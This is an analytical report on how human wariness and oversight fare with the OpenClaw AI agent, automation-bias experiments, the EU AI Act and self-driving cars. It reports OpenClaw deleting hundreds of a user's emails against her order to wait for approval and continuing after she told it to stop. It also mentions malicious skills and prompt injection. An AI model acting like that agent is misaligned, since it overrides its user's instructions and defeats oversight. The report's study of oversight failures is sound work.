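In late January, when the agent was still called Clawdbot, a security audit found 512 vulnerabilities, eight of them critical. Around the same time, the project gained 20,000 stars in a single day, and some American shops ran out of the Mac mini, a small computer that many people bought to run the agent. According to Kaspersky, criminals published more than 230 malicious skills between 27 January and 1 February, which posed as useful tools and stole passwords and other data. Users downloaded these skills thousands of times.

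Employers reacted within weeks. On 9 February, Financial News (2026) reported that the South Korean technology companies Naver, Kakao and Danggeun had restricted OpenClaw at work. Kakao's notice covered its internal network and work devices. Meta and other large technology companies banned OpenClaw, according to OECD's *OpenClaw AI Agent Faces Security Vulnerabilities and Corporate Bans* (2026). By then, OpenClaw had more than twice as many stars as when Palo Alto Networks issued its warning.

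China both restricted and promoted OpenClaw more heavily. In March, government agencies and state-owned companies, including the largest banks, told staff not to install it on office computers. For some employees the ban extended to personal phones on the company network, according to The Star's *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* (2026). Yet Reuters reported that leading Chinese AI companies and several local governments had promoted it over the previous month. The Online Citizen's *China restricts OpenClaw AI on government devices amid security concerns* (2026) describes some users who changed their minds and paid to have it removed.

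OpenClaw gained stars more slowly after February, but crazes usually slow down even without warnings. Digital Watch's *OpenClaw faces rising security pushback in South Korea* said that use was still growing despite the bans. Steinberger wrote on the OpenClaw blog that many people called his project insecure and "People used it anyway".

### The deleted inbox

Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, works on making AI systems do what people intend. In February 2026 she asked OpenClaw to go through her email and suggest what to archive or delete, and told it to do nothing until she approved. It deleted hundreds of messages. She told it from her phone to stop, but it kept going. "I had to RUN to my Mac mini like I was defusing a bomb," she wrote. She then shut down its processes by hand.

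Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports her explanation. A language model can hold only a limited amount of text at once, so when a session outgrows the limit, the agent replaces earlier text with a shorter version, a step developers call compaction. Her real inbox was big enough to trigger compaction, and the instruction to wait was lost in the process. She had also removed every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's settings files, and never worked out whether she had missed one.

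Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, concludes from the incident that an instruction in ordinary language isn't necessarily an enforced limit. Yue's request for confirmation was only text for the model to read. Access that let the agent read email but not delete it would have prevented the deletions even if the model forgot her request. The agent later apologised and said it had saved her rule to its memory, but that memory is also text and doesn't enforce the rule.

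This is one anecdote, but it casts some doubt on the idea that people can safely extend trust step by step. Yue was an expert and was rightly wary of letting the agent delete emails. She had also started with a small practice inbox, where everything went well for weeks, and she said this had made her overconfident. The practice inbox couldn't have revealed the fault because it was too small to trigger compaction.

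### Why a willing minority is enough

Surveys describe typical people, who don't install OpenClaw. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an agent is available to 1,000 people and 95% refuse to give it full access, using it only for a couple of small jobs a week. The other 5% give it full access and let it run.

| Group | People | Actions per person per week | Chance of danger | Dangerous actions per week |
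|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse full access | 950 | 2 | 0.1% | 1.9 |
| Grant full access | 50 | 200 | 1% | 100 |

The 50 enthusiasts account for 98% of the dangerous actions. If worry led the other 950 to stop using the agent altogether, the total would fall by less than 2%. The total would almost double if 50 of them became enthusiasts, even though the refusal rate in a survey would fall only from 95% to 90%.

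Widespread refusal still prevents most of the harm here. If all 1,000 people had granted full access, there would have been 2,000 dangerous actions a week instead of about 102. But reluctance can't bring harm below the level produced by the people who do grant access, and even a small share of a large population can be many people. In a country of 300 million, one person in a thousand is 300,000 people.

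Agents can also harm people who had no say in installing them. Someone who never installs an agent won't lose an inbox the way Yue did, but their messages may sit in the inbox of a friend who did install one. According to Krebs on Security, Jamieson O'Reilly, a professional security tester, warned on X that an outsider who reached a badly configured installation could read months of private conversations and pose as the owner to the owner's contacts.

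Krebs on Security also describes an attack on Cline, a coding assistant, that installed OpenClaw on thousands of computers without their owners' consent. Criminals have chosen to use OpenClaw too. The DFIR Report (2026), which publishes investigations of computer intrusions, found that the operator of a large data-theft campaign used OpenClaw and Claude Code in daily work. If one such person is enough to cause a harm, other people's refusal to use agents does not prevent it.

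### Did refusal limit the damage?

The same events can be read more favourably. Employers kept OpenClaw off many of the computers where a mistake would do the most harm, such as those in China's largest banks. Shea-Blymyer thought it good that hobbyists tried OpenClaw first, because companies could learn from their failures before adopting it. Bad publicity also created a market for safer versions. Palazzolo reported in *Nvidia, Startups Race to Make OpenClaw Safer to Use* that incidents like Yue's had cooled enthusiasm and that companies were preparing such versions to sell.

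Some users also seem wary of the right things. In *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026), 20 computer science students used OpenClaw for five everyday tasks. They were happy to let it find files and plan a schedule. They trusted it least when it emailed a professor, rating their trust at 3.1 on a five-point scale and their wish for it to ask first at 4.65. Having it check which version of an assignment to hand in was a higher-stakes task but worried them less, apparently because they could check the answer themselves. Because the researchers chose the agent and filled the study computer with made-up documents, the study suggests what ordinary people might want but doesn't show how enthusiasts behave.

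In *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use*, Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify 73,093 Reddit posts by people describing their own use of OpenClaw between January and April. Compared with posts on other topics, those about what the agent could access, what it cost and when it had to ask permission were especially likely to raise something the user valued. Many users therefore did think about limits, but when they described supervising the agent, they mostly reported that it fell short of what they wanted. James Wilson, a technology editor interviewed by Krebs on Security, thought that many people installed OpenClaw on their laptops without any isolation.

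Nobody seems to have measured whether the bans prevented harm, which would require incident records from similar companies with and without a ban. SecurityScorecard linked 549 of its 40,214 exposed installations to earlier breaches, but that doesn't show that attackers got in through OpenClaw. The bans probably protected the systems they covered. They didn't cover home computers, and LeMagIT's *Meilleures pratiques de sécurité OpenClaw pour les RSSI* warns security chiefs that staff may adopt the agent even without their approval. The favourable reading therefore holds best inside organisations that could enforce a rule, while individuals who were cautious mainly protected themselves.

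### The project in late 2026

Steinberger joined OpenAI in February. He wrote on his blog, steipete, that he wanted to build an agent even his mother could use, and that this would need much more thought about safety. OpenClaw now belongs to an American non-profit foundation. OpenAI is one of the foundation's major donors, and Steinberger still makes the technical decisions. Large companies have moved from banning OpenClaw to building on it. Nvidia offers a version with added security, and Microsoft uses the code in agents for businesses. In March Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said every company needed an "OpenClaw strategy", according to Axios' *Welcome to the AI agent arms race* (2026).

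The software is probably safer than it was. Between 10 January and 30 April the project received 1,309 security reports. It published 535 and, on its own judgement, rejected 746 as invalid, including 95 of the 109 submitted as critical. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026) summarises an outside audit that the security firm Trail of Bits finished in September. The firm confirmed 24 vulnerabilities, two of them serious and none critical, and the project fixed all those it could act on. The drop from 512 to 24 doesn't measure the improvement, because different auditors counted in different ways. The audit was also part of an OpenAI programme, so a donor was involved. It came late, months after Steinberger wrote that companies were already running OpenClaw in production.

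Users haven't always welcomed security fixes. Some complained about tighter limits on which files the agent could access, according to GitHub, and Steinberger acknowledged that some fixes had taken features away from ordinary users. Version 2.0, released at the end of August, made installation easier and added security controls, but left the sandbox off by default. It also stores passwords and other secrets unencrypted, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026).

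OpenClaw still makes serious mistakes. *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (2026) reports that it completed 42% of a set of errands, while Fo, an agent that ran with the researchers' own instructions, completed 71%. In runs that contained a trap, OpenClaw kept the user's trust 74% of the time and Fo 94%. Some of OpenClaw's failures came from missing tools rather than bad judgement. In November, *OpenClaw is creating a new privileged access problem for security teams* (Perry, 2026) was still warning companies about how much the agent can access.

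It remains unclear how many people still use OpenClaw. When version 2.0 was released, TechSpot wrote that most people had moved on to agents inside apps they already pay for, which do most of the same work. If so, they switched to something more convenient and are still delegating tasks to agents.

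## Experiments on how checking declines when automation is usually right

Since the early 1990s, psychologists have used flight simulators to measure the kind of overconfidence that Summer Yue described. They call it complacency when people check an automated system less than its real error rate warrants, and automation bias when people follow a machine's wrong advice or miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it. Both matter here because once a wary user has let an agent act, her main protection is reading what it asks permission to do.

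### Watching the gauges

Later work builds on the experiment in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993). Forty people used a flight simulation on a PC in four half-hour sessions. They kept a target centred with a joystick and moved fuel between tanks by hand, while a program checked the gauges for faults.

Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, give more detail on what appears to be the first of the paper's two experiments, with 24 adults. Sixteen times every ten minutes, one of four gauges drifted out of range. If the program detected the drift, a red light came on and the program fixed the fault in four seconds. If the program missed it, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to spot the drift and press a key.

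One group used a program whose reliability stayed constant. It caught 14 of the 16 faults in every ten-minute block for half of that group, and 9 for the other half. The other group used a program that alternated between catching 14 and catching 9 from block to block. On average, both groups had the same number of missed faults to find. Everyone knew that the program was imperfect and that they were responsible for catching its failures.

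People with the alternating program were soon finding more than 80% of the faults it missed. People with the constant program found far fewer, and the gap widened as the sessions went on. For the last 20 minutes, the researchers switched the program off, leaving people to monitor the gauges alone. The constant group then improved but still did worse than the alternating group.

People relaxed their checking even when the constant program caught only 9 of 16 faults, and their checking was not significantly different when it caught 14. The subgroups were small, so the experiment could have missed a modest difference. The researchers' explanation, borrowed from the psychologist Ellen Langer, is that people form an impression of a device when they first use it, and the impression hardens if the device keeps behaving the same way. If that's right, complacency comes from consistent behavior at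 least as much as from good performance.

The 1993 paper also found that people watched the gauges very well with either kind of program when that was their only task, and became complacent only when they had other work to do. Users of agents nearly always have other work, since that is why they delegated.

### Missed alarms and bad advice

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared people who had a computer aid with people who had none. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), 80 student volunteers used a basic flight simulator, half of them with an aid that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended what to do. The aid was very reliable but not perfect. When it failed, the students who had it performed far worse than those who relied on the instruments alone.

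This result is more worrying than the one about gauges because the aid made students worse at using their instruments. They could have done as well as the students without the aid by ignoring it and reading the instruments.

In 2010 Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed two decades of such research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. They concluded that complacency affects experts as well as beginners and that simple practice doesn't overcome it. They also concluded that automation bias affects teams as well as individuals and that training or instructions don't prevent it. They attributed both problems largely to attention, because people who trust a machine look elsewhere or look without taking in what they see.

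### Doctors with AI advice

In the best-known medical test, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues showed radiologists breast X-rays, each with a suggested score for how suspicious it looked. The radiologists wrongly believed that the scores came from a new AI product. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, 27 radiologists read 50 X-rays. The first ten suggested scores were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

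Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of the X-rays correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% and 19.8% correctly. Experience helped a good deal when the suggestion was wrong, but even the very experienced radiologists misrated most of those X-rays. Ten correct suggestions were enough to build that much trust, though radiologists would presumably lose it again if a real product erred on 30% of cases.

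An eye-tracking study covered in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* supports Parasuraman and Manzey's view about attention. When the AI wrongly indicated no cancer, the share of cancers the typical reader found fell from 71% to 39%. Readers also looked at the cancers less often and for less time.

Doctors trained in the weaknesses of AI are still prone to automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). For half of the physicians, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations.

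About 70% of participants in each group consulted the AI, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Physicians offered sound advice scored 84.9% for their reasoning, and those offered flawed advice scored 73.3%, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with sound advice and 76.1% with flawed advice. Since only half of the recommendations in the flawed-advice group contained errors, and some physicians never looked at them, performance probably suffered more when a physician did read bad advice.

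GPT-4o was released in 2024, and newer models make fewer mistakes, so doctors who use them should get bad advice less often than these physicians did. They may not be any better at spotting it, though.

Evidence from real clinics is more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a randomised trial in which some specialists saw patients with the help of a chatbot called PreA. To check whether these specialists were just adopting its text, the researchers tested whether a classifier could tell their notes from those of specialists without PreA. The classifier did little better than guessing, and diagnoses, test orders and treatment plans didn't differ significantly between the two groups. This suggests the doctors kept thinking for themselves. But the researchers didn't plant errors in the chatbot's reports, so we can't tell how many the doctors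 would have caught.

### How many planted errors reviewers catch

Approving an agent's action is more like checking someone else's draft than making a diagnosis, and a few recent studies have tested people on similar tasks. In a 2025 experiment by Biro and colleagues, which *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) summarises, physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos after the researchers had deliberately made about a quarter of the ratings wrong.

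Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, ran the largest of these experiments, with 1,372 participants in all. Participants answered reasoning puzzles and could consult a chatbot, but the researchers secretly controlled whether it was right. They consulted it on more than half of the puzzles. Compared with people who had no chatbot, their accuracy rose by 25 percentage points when it was right and fell by 15 when it was wrong. Using it also made them more confident, even after errors. In the third experiment, covered in PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, half of the 450 participants got a 20-cent bonus and were told immediately whether each answer was right.

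| Who was checking | What they checked | Share of wrong outputs caught | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | AI-drafted messages to patients | About 25–33% | *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* |
| Experts | AI ratings of teaching videos | 44% | *EduPanel* |
| Participants without bonus or feedback | A chatbot's answers to puzzles | 20% | PsyPost |
| Participants with bonus and feedback | A chatbot's answers to puzzles | 42% | PsyPost |

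In each row of the table, people missed more than half of the errors. The experts in *EduPanel* caught 55% of the largest errors and 29% of the smallest. They also objected to 10% of the correct ratings. A reviewer of permission prompts with the same false-alarm rate would delay a lot of harmless work.

These tasks differ from approving a command, and a command to delete a folder may be easier to judge than a teaching score. But wrong outputs were common in most of these experiments, while dangerous actions are much rarer in ordinary use, which makes them harder to catch.

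### One dangerous prompt in 50, or one in 1,000

Suppose a programmer answers 50 permission prompts a day and needs 30 seconds to check one properly. One prompt in 50 is dangerous with a mediocre agent, compared with one in 1,000 with a good agent. All the numbers are invented, including the catch rates, which reflect the assumption that she checks much less carefully with the good agent.

| | One in 50 | One in 1,000 |
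|---|---|---|
| How often she meets a dangerous prompt | About once a day | About once in 20 days |
| Chance that her last 100 prompts were all safe | 13% | 90% |
| Checking time for each dangerous prompt she meets | 25 minutes | 8 hours 20 minutes |
| Assumed catch rate | 80% | 20% |
| Dangerous actions that get through, per 1,000 prompts | 4 | 0.8 |

With the mediocre agent, she sees dangerous prompts often enough to stay alert and learn what they look like. With the good one, she will usually have seen only safe prompts for days, and she has to do a full working day of checking to find one dangerous prompt. Each time she clicks "allow" without reading and nothing happens, she learns that reading was unnecessary. Because she is nearly always right about that, the habit of clicking without reading is hard to break.

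People are also more likely to miss things that are rare even when no machine is advising them. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed an experiment in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and healthy. When only 10% of the images showed cancerous cells, the students missed 51.1% of the cancerous ones, although they knew the proportion in advance. They missed a smaller share when cancerous cells were more common. People who expect the answer to be "no" say "no" more readily, so some of the decline in catching errors would occur even if a user never came to trust her agent.

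Adding reviewers didn't help. When Epping and colleagues took the majority view of several students, the miss rate at 10% went up, because a majority vote amplifies whatever most people do. Letting any single reviewer block an action would avoid this but cause more false alarms.

In the last row of the table, however, the programmer is still five times safer even though she has become four times worse at catching danger, because there is much less danger to catch. She would lose that advantage if delegation or the damage per accident grew more than fivefold, which is quite possible with an agent that never seems to go wrong.

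### When checking less is reasonable

A programmer who stops reading prompts from a very reliable agent may simply have better uses for her time. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, works out when that is true. Checking pays only if the error rate is above a break-even point:

break-even error rate = average time to find an error ÷ (cost of missing it − cost of repairing it)

In Lijo's example, checking for an error takes five minutes on average, repairing one takes ten, and missing one wastes ten hours (600 minutes). Checking therefore saves time on average only when the error rate is above 5 ÷ 590, or about 0.85%. It saves time at a rate of one error in 50 but not at one in 1,000.

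By Lijo's formulas, a worker whose tool makes an error in one of every 50 drafts should spend just over four minutes checking each draft. She will catch about 58% of the errors, leaving errors in 0.85% of drafts. If the tool improves to one error in 1,000 drafts, she should stop checking, and only 0.1% of drafts will contain an error. She isn't complacent by the definition above, even though she catches no errors, because she is checking exactly as much as the error rate warrants.

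This is a good objection to treating every decline in checking as a failure, and it may apply to some of the experiments. Lijo discusses a study in which management consultants used AI on a task chosen to be just beyond its abilities. They finished faster than consultants without AI and were 19 percentage points less likely to be right. They may have trusted the AI too much, but little depended on their answers, and a well-informed worker with little at stake would also have checked less.

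The argument is weaker for agents that can do serious damage. With the same checking and repair times, an error rate of one in 1,000 justifies checking once the loss from a missed error exceeds about 84 hours of work. The loss from a deleted customer database could easily exceed that. The formula also works only if the error rate is stable, and it won't be under prompt injection, because the attacker chooses when the agent misbehaves.

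Users would also have to know the error rate, and they rarely do. Lijo calculates that a worker must check 352 drafts in a row without finding an error before she can be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.85%. To be as confident that it is below one in 1,000, she needs about 3,000 error-free drafts in a row, all on the same kind of task. Yue's weeks with a practice inbox were not such a test. The people watching the gauges also didn't adjust to the error rate, since they checked about as little when the program missed seven faults as when it missed two.

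Overestimating a tool's reliability does more harm than underestimating it. In Lijo's example, when errors are frequent enough and a worker thinks the tool is ten times better than it is, the loss is 33.5 minutes per task, counting the extra errors. The loss is seven minutes if the worker thinks the tool is ten times worse than it is. So people who can't tell how reliable an agent is should lean towards distrust.

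Lijo's experiment suggests that AI reviewers also check less when told that errors are rare. One model checked another model's business briefs against company filings. When its instructions understated the error rate by a factor of ten, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, instead of none.

### What kept people checking

Varying the program's reliability kept people alert in the 1993 experiment, but no company is going to make its agent worse on purpose. A more practical version is to plant test cases. Epping and colleagues tried something similar on DiagnosUs, a platform where people label medical images for prizes. Cancerous cells made up 20% of the unlabelled images. The researchers mixed in images with known answers and told workers after each one whether they had been right. When the share of cancerous cells among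 the known images rose from 20% to 50%, workers missed fewer of the cancerous cells in the unlabelled images but raised more false alarms. A coding agent could likewise show an occasional fake prompt for a dangerous action and tell the user if she had approved it, though users might dislike being tested.

Bonuses and instant feedback doubled the rate at which Shaw and Nave's participants rejected wrong answers, but the participants still accepted most wrong answers. Instant feedback is hard to provide outside a laboratory. A user who approves an action that leaks her passwords may find out weeks later or not at all.

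Evidence is mixed on whether accountability makes people check automation more. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested professional pilots in simulated flights and made some of them accountable for their performance, which had no significant effect. But pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors. Conscientious pilots may both feel accountable and check more, in which case a company couldn't get the same result by telling staff they are responsible for what their agents do. The pilots also tended to remember seeing confirming signals that had never appeared, so users' own reports of whether they checked are probably unreliable.

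*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, reports that explaining an AI's recommendation doesn't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increases trust in wrong recommendations. People also defer more when an answer is harder to verify. A permission prompt that fluently explains why a command is necessary could therefore increase misplaced trust. Showing which files the command will delete gives the user something she can check.

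### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to build high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of the tendency to rely on it too much, which the article calls automation bias.

These rules do not apply yet. The EU amended the law in May 2026, partly because the technical standards for high-risk systems were late, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026. The rules now take effect on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*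 (Mills, 2026) reports that the delay did not change the oversight duties for Annex III systems.

Awareness is probably the least useful thing the article asks for. The people watching the gauges knew that the program would miss faults, and the physicians in Pakistan had spent 20 hours learning about AI and its errors. The power to override or stop a system is more useful, but only to someone who has noticed that something is wrong. A regulator could instead ask companies to plant errors and report how many their overseers catch.

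The article also does not cover many of these agents. An agent that ranks job applicants would normally count as high-risk, but one that edits an online shop's code or tidies an inbox generally would not.

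## Driving automation: public fear and inattentive drivers

Drivers and taxi passengers can refuse automation, unlike volunteers in a flight simulator, who have to use whatever the researchers give them. For ten years, most Americans have told pollsters that they would be afraid to ride in a self-driving car. Automated driving therefore tests whether widespread fear keeps a risky machine off the road. It also tests how carefully people supervise a machine when a missed error could kill them.

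### Supervised cars and driverless cars

In Level 2 driving automation, the car steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver must watch the road and stay in control throughout. Tesla's Autopilot, GM's Super Cruise and Ford's BlueCruise are Level 2 systems, according to the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026). Reuters (2025) notes that Tesla's Full Self-Driving also needs supervision, despite its name.

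At Level 4, the car does all the driving under certain conditions, such as within one city, and nobody inside has to pay attention. Robotaxis, which are driverless taxis hailed with an app, work this way. A Level 5 car would drive itself anywhere at any time, but nobody sells one yet.

People who are wary of robotaxis can decline to ride in them, but a passenger's wariness doesn't make the ride safer. In a Level 2 car, which the driver must supervise constantly, the driver's wariness is the main safeguard, much as it is when someone using an AI agent reads every permission prompt.

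### Ten years of fear

Since 2016 the American Automobile Association (AAA), a motoring club, has regularly asked drivers whether they would be afraid to ride in a fully self-driving car. In the first survey, three in four said yes (Automotive Fleet, *75% of U.S. Drivers Fear Self-Driving Cars*, 2016). The next figure was 78%, which AAA called unchanged (Fortune, 2017). The share then fell to 63%, but rose to 73% by the spring of 2018, after several widely reported crashes, two of them fatal (Hawkins, *Self-driving car crashes put a dent in consumer trust, poll says*). Automotive Fleet's *Survey Reveals Increasing Fear of Self-Driving Cars* and FI Showroom's *Drivers Fear Driverless Tech* (2025) give later figures.

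| AAA survey | Drivers afraid to ride | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2016 | 75% | Automotive Fleet |
| Early 2017 | 78% | Fortune |
| Late 2017 | 63% | Hawkins |
| Spring 2018 | 73% | Hawkins |
| 2022 | 55% | Automotive Fleet |
| January 2023 | 68% | Automotive Fleet |
| 2024 | 66% | FI Showroom |
| January 2025 | 61% | FI Showroom |

The 2023 survey had a margin of error of 4.3 percentage points. If the others were about as precise, the changes of ten points or more are real, but the fall from 66% to 61% could be due to chance. Less fear doesn't necessarily mean more trust. In 2025, only 13% said they would trust a self-driving car, and 26% were unsure.

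Other surveys found little change into 2026. JD Power's index of public confidence in self-driving vehicles stood at 39 out of 100 in both 2024 and 2026, even though the share of people who could correctly identify full automation rose from 43% to 58% (*Confidence in Self-Driving Vehicles Remains Stalled*, 2026). In February 2026, 71% of Americans told the Pew Research Center that they would be uncomfortable in a driverless car (Bishop, *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car*, 2026).

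Crashes are the obvious explanation for the jumps in fear, and the timing of the 2018 jump fits. Greg Brannon, AAA's director of automotive research, blamed crashes for the 2023 jump, but the crashes he mentioned happened because drivers relied too much on existing technology. If he was right, crashes in cars that drivers were supposed to supervise made the public more afraid of fully self-driving cars.

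The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety surveyed about 2,000 people a year from 2019 to 2025 and analysed the answers of licensed drivers who said they understood at least something about automation. Among these drivers, trust in Level 2 rose and every concern about it declined, while trust in Levels 4 and 5 fell. By 2025, 80.6% were very or extremely concerned about a malfunction at Level 5, compared with 47.2% at Level 2. Only 44% were that concerned about relying too much on a Level 2 system. The Foundation suspects that news reports of robotaxis passing stopped school buses and driving through police scenes contributed to the distrust of higher levels.

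So people became more relaxed about cars that require them to stay alert. In Lee and See's terms, this distrust has poor specificity, because bad news about one system reduces trust in another.

### How experience changes fear

People who have tried automated driving are much less afraid of it. In the Pew survey, 40% of those who had ridden in a driverless car would be extremely or very comfortable in one, compared with 5% of everyone else. Part of this gap must be self-selection, since frightened people avoid such rides. Parents show a similar pattern. According to InsideEVs, about 30% of parents in areas served by the robotaxi company Waymo would let their children ride in a robotaxi, compared with 12% in cities without Waymo. The places with and without Waymo may differ in other ways, but living near robotaxis doesn't seem to make people more afraid of them.

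Drivers also became much more trusting of semi-autonomous features after using them, according to AAA's 2016 survey. That trust may be deserved for automatic emergency braking, which brakes when the driver fails to. It is more dangerous for features that do most of the driving and rely on the driver to intervene.

### Robotaxis spread anyway

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, was operating in 14 cities by September 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). It completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California alone that month, or about 357,000 a week (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

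A small minority can provide that much business. If each customer took four rides a month (an invented figure), about 380,000 people, roughly 1% of the state's population, would account for all of Waymo's rides in California. In the Pew survey, 7% of adults said they would be extremely or very comfortable riding in a driverless car, which is more than enough. Waymo, like OpenClaw, does not need most people to be willing to use it.

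Tesla's entry into the market shows that little else is needed. On 3 September 2026 it began commercial service in Austin, Texas, with the Cybercab, a two-seat car without a steering wheel or pedals. Passengers can press a button to make the car pull over when it is safe. At the time, 420 of Tesla's autonomous vehicles were registered in Texas, 45 of them Cybercabs, according to Xinhua's *Tesla launches driverless Cybercab service in U.S. Austin* (2026).

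Carmakers in the United States certify their own vehicles, so Tesla didn't need the federal safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), to approve the Cybercab first. Tesla told the agency that the car met all applicable safety standards. NHTSA opened an audit on the day the service began, partly to examine whether Tesla had certified the car by deciding that some standards didn't apply to it (*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). In October, the agency began considering a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis speed in school zones. The petitioner supplied links to three videos, and the agency's file, *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026), lists no crashes or injuries.

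Both reviews began after the cars had started carrying passengers. Public opinion can't stop a robotaxi company by itself, but a regulator still can, as happened with Cruise, without waiting for public opinion.

Nobody asks other road users for their consent, either. In the JD Power survey, only 16% were comfortable sharing the road with self-driving semi-trucks, but a driver who objects can do little except take another route. Hubbard reports that Waymo's robotaxis have no passengers for nearly half of their miles in California. On those miles, the only people at risk are people who didn't order the car.

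### Did fear slow robotaxis down?

Fear probably kept some people out of robotaxis. In Los Angeles County, 5% of residents had used one in the past year, compared with 28% who had used an ordinary ride-hailing service such as Uber, according to *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026). Only 9% thought driverless cars were safe from crashes, the lowest rating of any form of transport in the survey. Price, waiting times and Waymo's limited service area may also explain some of the gap in use. Fear can also put people off rides with a human driver, since only 13% of women considered these safe from harassment or crime, compared with 21% for driverless rides.

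It is less clear that this reluctance reduced the number of robotaxis on the road. When Waymo opened its service in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, tens of thousands of people had already signed up for access. A company with a waiting list is short of cars or permission to run them, so losing some frightened customers has little effect on how many cars it deploys. Demand could matter more as fleets grow. Waymo had a slow summer in California before its record September. Its cars drove many miles empty, but that doesn't prove it lacked customers, because a taxi also has to drive to its next passenger.

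People's fear of driverless cars has faded more slowly than Yue's caution did with her practice inbox. In Gallup polling reported by James in *More Americans See Driverless Car Future; Few Show Interest*, 19% of Americans said in 2025 that they would own or lease a driverless car, the same share as in 2018. Over the same period, the share who expected such cars to be common within five years rose from 19% to 31%, which suggests that many people expect the technology to spread but don't want to use it themselves.

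### What drivers do when the car drives

The best evidence on people who do delegate comes from month-long road studies by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research group, and the AgeLab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The researchers lent volunteers cars with equipment that recorded what the drivers did.

The first study, described in IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*, followed 20 people in Massachusetts. Ten drove a Range Rover Evoque with adaptive cruise control, which manages speed and the distance to the car in front. The other ten drove a Volvo S90 with adaptive cruise control and Pilot Assist, which also steers. The longer people used Pilot Assist, the more likely they were to take both hands off the wheel or handle a phone, according to the paper on the Volvo drivers, *Disengagement from driving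 when using automation during a 4-week field trial*. When they used only cruise control and still had to steer, they were no more disengaged than when they drove unaided.

*Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* compared 29 Volvo drivers in three groups, whose cars had different versions of Pilot Assist. In two groups, drivers were more likely to be distracted or to have both hands off the wheel in the third and fourth weeks than in the first two. The third group was highly distracted from the start, so it had less room to get worse. Some drivers seem to trust the system as soon as they get in, rather than beginning carefully.

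The Tesla study is the most informative about checks on attention. Fourteen people who had never used Autopilot or a similar system drove a 2020 Model 3 for a month. The car used a sensor that detected force on the steering wheel to judge whether they were paying attention. If the sensor detected none, the car showed a reminder, then stronger warnings, and finally slowed down and locked the driver out of Autopilot.

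In just over 12,000 miles with Autopilot on, the drivers triggered 3,858 warnings, or about one every three miles. About half came while the driver had a hand on the wheel but wasn't moving it enough for the sensor, Electronics360 reports. Many warnings therefore interrupted people who were arguably doing what the car required, while a driver looking at a phone could avoid them by occasionally tugging the wheel. IIHS titled its summary of the research *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems*. IIHS president David Harkey said that if the car trains people to think that paying attention means nudging the wheel every few seconds, they will do that, as quoted by the Colorado Department of Transportation.

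A nudge of the steering wheel is about as weak a sign of attention as a click on "allow" in an AI agent's permission prompt. Each shows that a person is present, but people can easily do either without looking.

These were small studies, and they measured distraction rather than crashes. But the drivers presumably knew that the cars were recording them, which should have made them more careful than usual. They also had far more at stake than the students who used a simulator or the radiologists who read test X-rays. They still stopped paying attention, even though missing an error at 60 miles per hour could have killed them.

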